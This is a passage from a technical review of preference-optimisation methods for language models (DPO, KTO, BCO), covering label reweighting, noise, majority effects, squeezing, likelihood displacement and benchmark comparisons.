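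A language model cannot make every possible answer to a coding prompt less likely, but it can lower the probability of the few answers that users judged and raise the probability of others that nobody has seen.

The remedy is to weight each undesirable example by how common its prompt is among the desirable examples compared with the undesirable ones:

weight(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the distributions of prompts in the two sets. In the example, complaints about writing get a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and complaints about coding get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The 20 writing complaints now count as 80 and the 80 coding complaints count as 20, which matches the thumbs-up set.

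Nobody knows p⁺ and p⁻ for real prompts, so Jung and colleagues train a second, much smaller classifier to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability that it came from the thumbs-up set. If that probability is 0.8, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This calculation assumes equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. When thumbs-down examples are ten times as common, the odds are ten times too low, and a developer who averages the two sets separately has to multiply the odds by ten.

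The weights restore the bound, but they cut the influence of complaints about code, the model's weak spot, to a quarter of what it was. Any kind of prompt that never received a thumbs-up would get a weight of zero. Most of the weight on the undesirable side now goes to 20 complaints about writing. A developer could instead weight the thumbs-up examples by the inverse ratio, which would make both sets 80% coding. Jung and colleagues also tried this, with mixed results.

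The correction also covers only prompts. It assumes that, for any given prompt, the good and bad answers behind the two sets follow the same distribution. This assumption could fail if, for example, most of the thumbs-up marks were given to answers from an older version of the model. The abstract of the conference version, published under the same title (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025), presents the bound and the reward shift but does not mention reweighting.

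### Wrong labels

BCO and KTO respond very differently to a wrong label. For a desirable answer, the strength of a BCO update is σ(δ − implicit reward), apart from a factor of β, which is the same curve as DPO's weight for a pair. BCO therefore updates most strongly on the answers that most contradict what the policy has learned, which is where mislabelled examples tend to collect. KTO does not, because its loss levels off, and this protects it against noise. BCO's loss can hardly level off in the same way, because it always stays above DPO's and so has to keep growing as an answer moves further to the wrong side.

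Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO update shrinks to zero as its implicit reward moves infinitely far from the reference point in either direction. (The proof assumes that the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays bounded.)

This protection against noise takes time to appear. At the start of training, every answer lies exactly at the reference point, where KTO gives examples the most weight. A mislabelled answer loses influence only after other examples have moved the policy in the opposite direction from its label. This will probably happen if the dataset contains a hundred similar answers with correct labels, but if no other answer resembles it, KTO will learn the wrong label much as it would learn a correct one.

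### When judges contradict one another

Some disagreements involve no mistake, because people simply prefer different answers. Suppose a share p of judges, more than half, prefers answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues work out what DPO does if these are the only two possible answers. The loss is smallest when σ(β × d(A) − β × d(B)) equals p. Rearranging gives

policy(A) / policy(B) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β) × reference(A) / reference(B)

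DPO thus multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the vote and on β. If those odds favour B strongly enough, B remains more likely than A after training, even though most judges prefer A. The table shows this for a reference model that gives A a 30% probability and B 70%.

| Share preferring A | β | Factor | A's probability at DPO's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
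| 60% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% |
| 51% | 0.1 | 1.49 | 39% |

With a 60 to 40 majority and β at 1, the minority's answer, B, keeps a lead of about 61 to 39. At a β of 0.1, a common setting, B stays ahead only if the reference model favours it by more than about 58 to 1. A larger majority raises this threshold. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed 73% of the time, which would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 if every pair were equally contested. With that split and a β of 0.1, the reference model would have to favour B by more than about 15 million to 1.

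Such ratios are less extreme than they look, because the probabilities of long answers differ by large factors. Six extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an answer 64 times less likely. A reference model could therefore give a short answer more than 58 times the probability of a slightly longer one because of length alone.

It is debatable whether this is a fault in DPO. The implicit reward ranks A above B, by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. B remains more probable because DPO is derived from the RLHF objective, which also penalises moving away from the reference model. A perfect reward model followed by perfect reinforcement learning would produce the same policy. A developer who dislikes the outcome can lower β.

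KTO converts each comparison into two labels, one for each response. If 60 of 100 judges prefer A to B, then A gets 60 desirable labels and 40 undesirable ones, and B gets the reverse. At any given position, the two kinds of label push equally hard in opposite directions, so A gets a net upward push of 20 and B a net downward push of 20. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that each KTO update raises A's probability relative to B's, whichever response the reference model prefers. They conclude that KTO has the better worst-case outcome.

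The theorem covers only the direction of an update, which is the same for any majority. With a 51 to 49 split, A still gains on B, but a tenth as strongly. Under this argument, A's share could keep growing until B had almost disappeared. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make people's preferences more uniform if developers used KTO widely. DPO favors the majority almost as much at a β of 0.1, where a 60% majority raises A from 30% to 96%.

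The proof also requires equal weights for the two labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues often recommend giving desirable examples a total weight one third higher than that of undesirable ones. With that weighting, if 55 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B, B gets an upward push of 45 × 4/3 = 60 and a downward push of 55. Both answers then have a net upward push and compete for probability, so the theorem no longer determines the outcome. Ethayarajh and colleagues also connect the result with intransitive feedback, but the theorem covers only two answers, and a cycle of preferences needs at least three.

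"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" recommends DPO when preference data contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO might ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. It predicts that KTO will do better when the data contain enough of either. The paper describes most public preference datasets as noisy because many people with different tastes contributed to them, and notes that feedback from models can be noisy too. It does not specify how much noise would make KTO the better choice.

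### Training as a measure of the gap between good and bad answers

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, examine what each loss would reach if training succeeded completely. Let P be the distribution of desirable answers and Q that of undesirable ones. With equal weights and averages over the two distributions, the total KTO loss is

1 − [ average of σ(s) over P − average of σ(s) over Q ]

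where s is the answer's position relative to the reference point, as before. To make the bracket as large as possible, σ(s) should be 1 for every answer that is more common in P than in Q, and 0 for every answer that is more common in Q. The bracket then equals the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. KTO's lowest possible loss is therefore 1 minus the total variation distance. For BCO, Haldar and colleagues get log 4 minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of P and Q from the midpoint between them.

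They also derive the policies at these optima. BCO multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by (P/Q)^(1/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. KTO keeps answers with P/Q above 1 and eliminates those with P/Q below 1. In the following invented example, the reference model gives each of three answers a probability of one third.

| Answer | P | Q | P/Q | BCO, β = 1 | BCO, β = 0.1 | KTO |
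|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At KTO's optimum, A and B are equal, although A's labels are much more favourable. BCO keeps the difference, and a low β exaggerates it.

For DPO, Haldar and colleagues find only a bound in terms of total variation. They believe that DPO's best policy also shifts probability towards answers with a higher P/Q, but they do not prove it. If the two answers in every pair are independent draws from P and Q, DPO's best policy has the same ratio formula as BCO's. Under that condition, and with matching prompts, comparisons and binary labels contain the same information about the best policy.

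Haldar and colleagues nonetheless expect DPO to be worse at separating safe answers from harmful ones. They simulated pairs of bell curves and found that, as the curves move apart, the quantity DPO estimates levels off sooner than the other divergences. But this result concerns the minimum value of the loss, and two losses can have different minimum values and still lead to the same policy, so it does not show that DPO's policy is worse.

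The theory also assumes that the policy can give each answer its optimal score, but the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must add up to one. Suppose the reference model already gives good answers to a prompt half the time, desirable and undesirable answers never overlap, and the desirable examples are a fair sample of its good answers. The total variation distance is then 1, so in theory KTO's loss could reach zero. But a policy that stopped giving bad answers altogether could only double the probability of the good ones, which is an implicit reward of 0.07 at a β of 0.1. Because KTO's reference point is never below zero, the loss on desirable answers cannot fall below about 0.48. BCO does better here because δ can become negative, leaving the rewards of good answers well above it. With many prompts, however, a single δ cannot be exactly right for all of them.

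P and Q must share their prompts, as in BCO's bound. In ordinary preference data, both answers to a harmless question are attempts to help, and one is better. Haldar and colleagues propose instead making the undesirable answer a refusal that would be right after a harmful request. They prove that, under their assumptions, the policy's probabilities then distinguish harmful from harmless prompts at least as clearly as with ordinary preference data. On a model with about a billion parameters, training on such data cut the success rate of adversarial prompts by 30% to 59% compared with ordinary preference data, depending on the training method.

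### What each format leaves out

Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and the model says 6 grams in one answer and 10 grams in another. Both are dangerous, since the usual maximum is 4 grams. A judge who has to pick one will choose 6 grams. The pair records only that choice, so DPO trains the model to favor 6 grams over 10. Binary labels would mark both answers as undesirable, but only if a person judged each one separately, because splitting the pair into labels would mark 6 grams as desirable.

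More comparisons between the same answers would not reveal how much people value them. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that two reward functions can predict identical comparisons but imply different values for the answers, provided that people's reference point stays fixed. With that point at zero and β at 1, KTO's curve assigns values of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88 to rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting 3 from every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged but lowers the values to 0.05, 0.12 and 0.27. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why KTO's advantage over DPO was greater with human judges than with a model as judge. However, the theorem does not show that KTO recovers the true values, and in those experiments KTO had no more information than DPO about whether both answers were bad.

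*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that DPO also doesn't determine how large the two probabilities are. In its example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.01, and the loss is at its minimum whenever the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition, with both answers more likely than under the reference model. So do 0.004 and 0.0002, with both less likely.

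Binary labels don't show which of two responses is better when both get the same label. For example, a clear and a clumsy explanation of the same theorem may both get a thumbs-up if both are correct. Labels also depend on each judge's standards. If a lenient judge approves of both explanations and a strict judge approves of neither, each explanation gets one thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. The labels then don't show that both judges thought the clear explanation was better, which a comparison would have recorded.

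When many people judge each answer, binary labels can rank answers by their approval rates. Suppose 90 out of 100 people approve of one answer and 60 out of 100 approve of another. The labels favour the first answer, but there are 150 desirable labels and only 50 undesirable ones. The usual correction for this imbalance, Ethayarajh and colleagues' rule, would give each undesirable label between two and three times the weight of a desirable one. If a desirable label has a weight of 1, the second answer has a total weight of 60 in its favour and at least 80 against it, so KTO makes it less likely even though most people approved of it.

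## Where probability goes when an answer is pushed down

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so training that makes one answer less likely must make others more likely. The DPO and KTO losses do not specify which answers gain probability. That depends on how a model converts its internal scores into probabilities, and on how much of the network different answers share.

### One step on four answers

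A model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / (sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j)))

Suppose training takes one gradient step on the logits to lower log p(y), with a learning rate of 1. The logit of y falls by 1 − p(y), and the logit of every other token rises by that token's own probability. The logits of likely tokens therefore rise more than those of unlikely ones.

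| Answer | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Pushing D down raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. A's logit rises so much more than the other two that B and C lose probability after rescaling, although training did not penalise them. D loses less than 0.04 while A gains 0.11, so most of A's gain comes from B and C. Pushing A down has a milder effect, because A has a lot of probability to lose and all three alternatives gain.

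For very small steps, an unpenalised answer gains only if its probability is higher than

(sum of the squares of all the probabilities) − p(y)

In this example, the squared probabilities add up to 0.435. When D is the target, the threshold is 0.385, and only A is above it. When A is the target, the threshold is negative, so every other answer gains. The threshold is higher when one answer dominates, because the sum of squares is large, and when the target is unlikely, because little is subtracted from that sum.

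A second step against D would leave the four answers at 0.81, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.003. This time D loses only 0.01, but A gains 0.10. Continuing to penalise an answer that is already very unlikely mostly moves probability between the other answers. Unlikelihood training largely avoids this because its push weakens as the target's probability falls, and would be only about a twentieth as strong for D. DPO's weight, by contrast, doesn't depend on how rare the rejected answer is.

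### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability on the most likely alternative the *squeezing effect*. They prove for a simple softmax classifier that a negative update always lowers the probability of the penalised answer and raises that of the most likely alternative. Whether the other answers gain or lose probability depends on the starting distribution.

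They expect strong squeezing in off-policy DPO, where the policy often considers the rejected answer unlikely, like D in the example. To check this, they trained models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of text for 500 of the prompts. These included the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random strings of words. Nearly all of the log-probabilities fell during DPO, and they fell faster if the model had gone through more SFT beforehand. They also fell faster for rephrasings of rejected answers than for rephrasings of chosen ones, which is some evidence that penalizing one answer also makes similarly worded answers less likely.

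To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked up the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the chosen answers themselves had risen from −130 to −90 during SFT. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that such sharply peaked predictions may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

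*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports a similar pattern for preferences about the correctness and efficiency of code. The chosen and rejected answers both lost probability during DPO, while the chosen answer's probability stayed stable during SFT.

If the trouble comes from penalising unlikely answers, making those answers more likely first should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tried this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO. Other answers then lost probability more slowly. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the results of this method to those of the usual procedure.

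| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected from training on rejected answers, but better after it. This fits the explanation, although the model also saw more varied answers during SFT, which may have helped in other ways.

### When the two pushes cancel

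The four-answer example contains only a negative update, but DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If both answers are single tokens, the model predicts them from the same prompt with the same logits. Raising log p(chosen) lowers every other token's logit by that token's probability, and lowering log p(rejected) raises every other token's logit by the same amount. These terms cancel, leaving only a rise of 1 in the chosen token's logit and a fall of 1 in the rejected token's.

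If C is the chosen answer and D the rejected one, the step raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.24 and lowers D's from 0.05 to 0.02. A, the most likely answer before the step, falls from 0.60 to 0.53, and B falls from 0.25 to 0.22. The chosen answer's probability cannot fall.

In longer answers, this cancellation applies only at the first token where the two answers differ. Identical tokens before that point drop out of the loss. After that point, the two answers' tokens follow different text, so every rejected token is pushed down in its own context with no opposing push, as D was in the first example. Ren and Sutherland accept that the pushes cancel when the contexts are identical. They argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar, but leave a detailed analysis of the interaction to later work.

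If a chosen token loses probability even when both answers are single tokens, the softmax cannot be the cause. The cause must be the network that produces the logits, which cannot adjust each logit independently.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers from the start to the end of training, even though the preference loss improves. Their prompts were statements from a dataset, and the model showed whether it agreed with each one by replying with a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". After SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the chosen token's average probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training.

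| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
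| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the fall is a poor measure of the harm. Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering "Yes", but the probability went to tokens such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which mean the same thing. Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* when they are much worse, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it answer "Yes".

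The results were similar for models without prior SFT and for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers. Displacement therefore doesn't require long answers, conflicting examples or prior SFT, all of which earlier researchers had proposed as causes.

Another proposed explanation implies that chosen answers must become less likely, but only to the extent that they are a random sample of what the reference model would write. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts the argument, which starts from the average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Over the reference model's own answers, this average is minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive, and a typical answer from the reference model must become less likely on average. In the earlier two-answer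 example, where training raised A from 0.5 to 0.9, the average is −0.51. But judges select the chosen answers, and if they always chose A in this example, the chosen answer would become more likely.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

A network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a *hidden embedding*. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called its *unembedding*. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives their inner product. DPO shifts the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a nonzero inner product with that difference.

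Suppose the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" differ in only one entry, which measures agreement. The entry is −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the chosen entry minus the rejected one is −1 − (−2) = 1, so DPO raises that entry of the hidden embedding. Raising it by 1 changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1.

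| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"No" has increased its lead over "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most probability because the direction from "Never" to "No" also points towards "Yes". Training changes the unembeddings too, which favours the chosen token and can outweigh this effect.

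Razin and colleagues prove that, for single tokens, the chosen token's log-probability is under more downward pressure when its unembedding has a larger inner product with the rejected token's. Other likely tokens add to the pressure if their unembeddings align with the difference between the two. For longer answers, hidden embeddings matter as well, because every token follows different text. This leads to a measure called the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

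CHES = S(chosen) · S(rejected) − S(chosen) · S(chosen)

where S is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts an answer's tokens, and the dot is the inner product. If S(chosen) is (2, 1) and S(rejected) is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If S(rejected) is (−1, 1) instead, the score is −1 − 5 = −6. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula simplifies the theory by giving every pair of token positions the same weight, and the theory itself treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely.

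The score nonetheless predicted displacement well in practice. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only the final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

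The score also depends on length. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues filter data with a version of the score that corrects for length.

### A model that refuses less after training to refuse

Razin and colleagues tested whether displacement could undo safety training by taking two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trying to make them refuse more. They sampled two answers to each prompt from the model itself and had a judge model label each as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. The DPO loss improved, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts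 on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts in the data, both answers were refusals, so DPO pushed down one refusal in favour of another. This is much like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and some of the probability went to compliance. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as they had on the full dataset.

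The answers in these pairs were sampled from the model itself, so they were on-policy at the start of training. That should have helped, because the squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected answer is unlikely. The damage occurred anyway, which suggests that similarity between the two answers is a separate hazard. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve general instruction-following, where displacement may often be benign, and they do not claim that DPO usually causes such damage.

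### Remedies

One remedy adds an SFT term to the DPO loss, so that the loss rises whenever the chosen answer loses probability. In the refusal experiment, this prevented the drop. When Razin and colleagues filtered the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, refusal rates rose more than with the SFT term. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

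Discarding at least 85% of the data is a large loss. The filter here tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, which a developer could have found from the judge's labels without calculating a score. The score should be more useful for data without such obvious categories, but Razin and colleagues had not yet tested whether filtering improves general instruction-following. In their experiments, DPO caused no displacement on a separate set of pairs that had answers from many models and labels from people.

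*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, uses a curriculum that organises training by the difficulty of each pair. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, MixDPO outperformed both DPO with an added SFT term and DPO-Positive, which adds a different correction to the loss. The comparison used general alignment benchmarks, so it does not show whether MixDPO would have protected the refusals.

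Other remedies limit the push on rejected answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks well below the chosen one. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but the reduction is often too small, and the remaining push can be large and noisy. On this view, preference training itself is sound, and squeezing comes from leaving the push on rejected answers unregulated. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* also softens this push and reports much less squeezing.

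*ACPO* (2026) constrains the two sides of the loss differently in vision-language models. Under ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of chosen answers rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of rejected answers fell to −25. ACPO kept the chosen reward fairly steady and achieved a slightly larger gap between the two. The paper presents the decline under DPO as likelihood displacement, but Razin and colleagues' definition requires chosen answers to become less likely than they were at the start of training. A reward of +2 normally means that they are still more likely than under the reference model, where training began.

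Another approach is to change the penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) studies penalties based on a function f(t), where t is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. It proves that such a penalty can prevent displacement only if f has its minimum at t ≥ 1. The usual KL penalty, t log t, has its minimum at t ≈ 0.37, where an answer has lost nearly two-thirds of its probability. A replacement called SquaredPO reduced displacement and matched DPO on standard benchmarks. However, the condition may not be sufficient, and most of the experiments used one model and one dataset.

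Researchers disagree about what causes displacement. *Suan* (2026) describes it as a structural consequence of the gradients in DPO and most of its relatives. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the implicit reward, which does not fully account for answers missing from the data. The paper finds that displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens and proposes an extra loss term that mainly corrects unlikely tokens. These explanations can both be partly right, since a pair can contain an unlikely rejected answer that also closely resembles the chosen one.

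### Displacement under KTO

KTO can show displacement too. Ethayarajh and colleagues observed that desirable answers also lose probability if the learning rate is too high, but this does not show which answers gained probability or whether they were worse. Razin and colleagues' theory covers losses based on the difference between two log-probabilities. They list KTO among the methods that remain to be investigated, so their refusal results may not hold for it.

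The softmax example applies directly to KTO. The data may contain no desirable answer to the same prompt as an undesirable one, so nothing cancels the side effects of pushing the undesirable answer down, even at the first token. But KTO's push fades once an answer is far below the reference point, while DPO's does not fade if both answers fall together. KTO may therefore squeeze more early in training and less later, but this is a prediction from the formulas, and the size of the difference would depend on the data and the learning rate.

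### Separating the negative updates

A log-probability curve combines the effects of raising good answers and lowering bad ones. Wang and colleagues separate them with a method called *endpoint probing*. They let a training run finish and record the final model's answers to a set of held-out prompts. These answers are the *endpoints*. They then return to copies of the model saved during the run and estimate whether a step on one part of the loss would have made the endpoints more likely. The score for each part is an inner product of gradients:

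score = ∇(SFT loss on the endpoints) · ∇(part of the training loss)

A positive score means that this part of the loss moves the model towards its final answers, and a negative score means the opposite. The scores add because gradients add. Suppose the endpoint gradient is (1, 2), the gradient for raising chosen answers is (2, 1), and the gradient for lowering rejected ones is (−1, −1). The two parts score 4 and −3, so the whole loss scores 1. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of taking a step and found an almost perfect correlation.

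They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and probed it with familiar prompts, held out from UltraFeedback, and unfamiliar ones from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They also probed models trained with PPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

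| Training and prompts | Raising good answers | Lowering bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, familiar prompts | Towards the endpoints | No clear effect |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, early | Towards | Away |
| DPO, unfamiliar prompts, late | Away | Towards |
| PPO, unfamiliar prompts | Towards | Away |
| GRPO, held-out prompts | Towards | Away |

Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal on unfamiliar prompts during DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative updates may help DPO generalise beyond its training data. The squeezing effect offers a less favourable explanation. The endpoints are mostly the final model's most probable answers, so pushing down bad answers late in training may simply reinforce answers that are already probable. But that would not by itself explain why familiar prompts show no clear effect. Wang and colleagues find that negative updates alone move the model steadily towards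 its endpoints, so the mixed results for DPO arise from combining them with positive updates.

In PPO, the two parts nearly cancel, leaving a total score slightly below zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that negative updates keep the model exploring alternatives instead of settling too early. They found that the two parts also oppose each other in GRPO on function calling, simulated customer service and mathematics, although the total score for mathematics stayed positive.

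On-policy data alone do not explain the difference. Wang and colleagues also ran a version of DPO that sampled new pairs from the policy before every update, and the roles again reversed partway through. This was a single run, but it suggests that the loss and the source of the judgements matter more than whose answers the model trains on.

### From gradients to behaviour

These analyses can show which part of a loss is moving a model in a particular direction at a given moment, but the answers users will see are harder to infer. A chosen answer with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷, so the model would practically never write it word for word, before or after training. A further fall in its probability matters only if other answers with the same meaning also become less likely, and nobody can add up the probabilities of all of those. Single-token replies and refusals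 avoid this difficulty because researchers can easily sort the outputs by meaning.

An endpoint score measures movement towards the final model's answers, whether or not they are good. Wang and colleagues therefore removed parts of the DPO loss and measured the win rate, which is how often a judge model preferred the resulting answers to those of the model after SFT. Removing the push on rejected answers early in training lowered the win rate, even though that push was then opposing movement towards the endpoints. Removing the push on chosen answers later, when it was the one opposing that movement, also lowered the win rate. So both pushes seem to help even when they oppose the direction of training, perhaps because each limits the other. However, the experiments did not rescale the remaining part of the loss, so they also changed the overall size of the updates.

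Wang and colleagues then designed a schedule that starts with more weight on chosen answers and gradually shifts it to rejected ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, several versions reached win rates of 84% to 88%, compared with 72% for ordinary DPO. On Llama3-8B they reached 70% to 78%, compared with 67%. These gains are hard to reconcile with the removal experiments, because the basic schedule also omits the rejected answers at the start and the chosen ones at the end, the same changes that had lowered the win rate. The gradual transition and the doubled weight on the remaining answers may account for the difference, but the gradient scores do not explain it.

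They also report gains from adjusting negative updates in PPO and GRPO, averaged over three runs. For function calling, however, the schedule they selected never weakened the negative updates by more than 0.1%. It is hard to see how such a small change could improve a model, and chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

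## Controlled comparisons of DPO, KTO and related methods

A fair comparison of two losses requires training copies of one model on the same judgements, tuning the settings for each loss separately, and scoring the results in the same way. Researchers usually use the same data and judge for both methods but often skip the tuning, because each extra setting they try requires another training run. This is a serious omission for DPO and KTO because both are sensitive to the learning rate and to β, and values that suit one may work poorly for the other.

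### The first experiments with KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven Pythia and Llama models, with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, on a mixture of three human preference datasets. They used the preference pairs for DPO and split the same pairs into separate desirable and undesirable examples for KTO. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers people had preferred in the datasets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

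After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference either way. In the same set-up, DPO added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a tie between DPO and KTO on small models is weak evidence that the two losses are equally good.

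Ethayarajh and colleagues also ran a simplified version of PPO on the same fixed answers, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. Surprisingly, it performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, although it was unstable and sensitive to its settings.

Human judges favoured KTO over DPO more strongly than GPT-4 did. Mistral-7B, trained on the OpenAssistant conversations, won 65.2% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4 after KTO and 60.0% after DPO, a difference within the margin of error. With human judges, who made 214 comparisons for each model, it won 72.9% after KTO and 62.1% after DPO, a significant difference. Individual human verdicts agreed with GPT-4's only about two-thirds of the time. When the model was trained with KTO on one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, it still won 63.1% of the comparisons judged by GPT-4.

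### Results on UltraFeedback

KTO's most striking lead came when a Mistral-7B model that had already undergone SFT on other conversations was trained for one pass through UltraFeedback. The table gives scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), hard reasoning tasks (BBH) and questions in several languages (TydiQA), and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by a model. The last four rows are variants of KTO.

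| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| DPO's curve, −log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

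KTO led DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 5.3 on TydiQA, where it also scored below the model it started from. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with a 200-question test. If the test was that size, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. KTO's lead over DPO would then be too large to attribute to chance, but the 4 points that KTO lost with a fixed reference point could be due to chance.

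Part of KTO's lead over DPO could have come from extra training steps. A batch of 32 contains 32 pairs for DPO but 32 single answers for KTO, so one pass through the same data gives KTO twice as many updates. When KTO was trained on only one answer per prompt, both methods had the same number of updates, and KTO still scored 50.0 on GSM8K.

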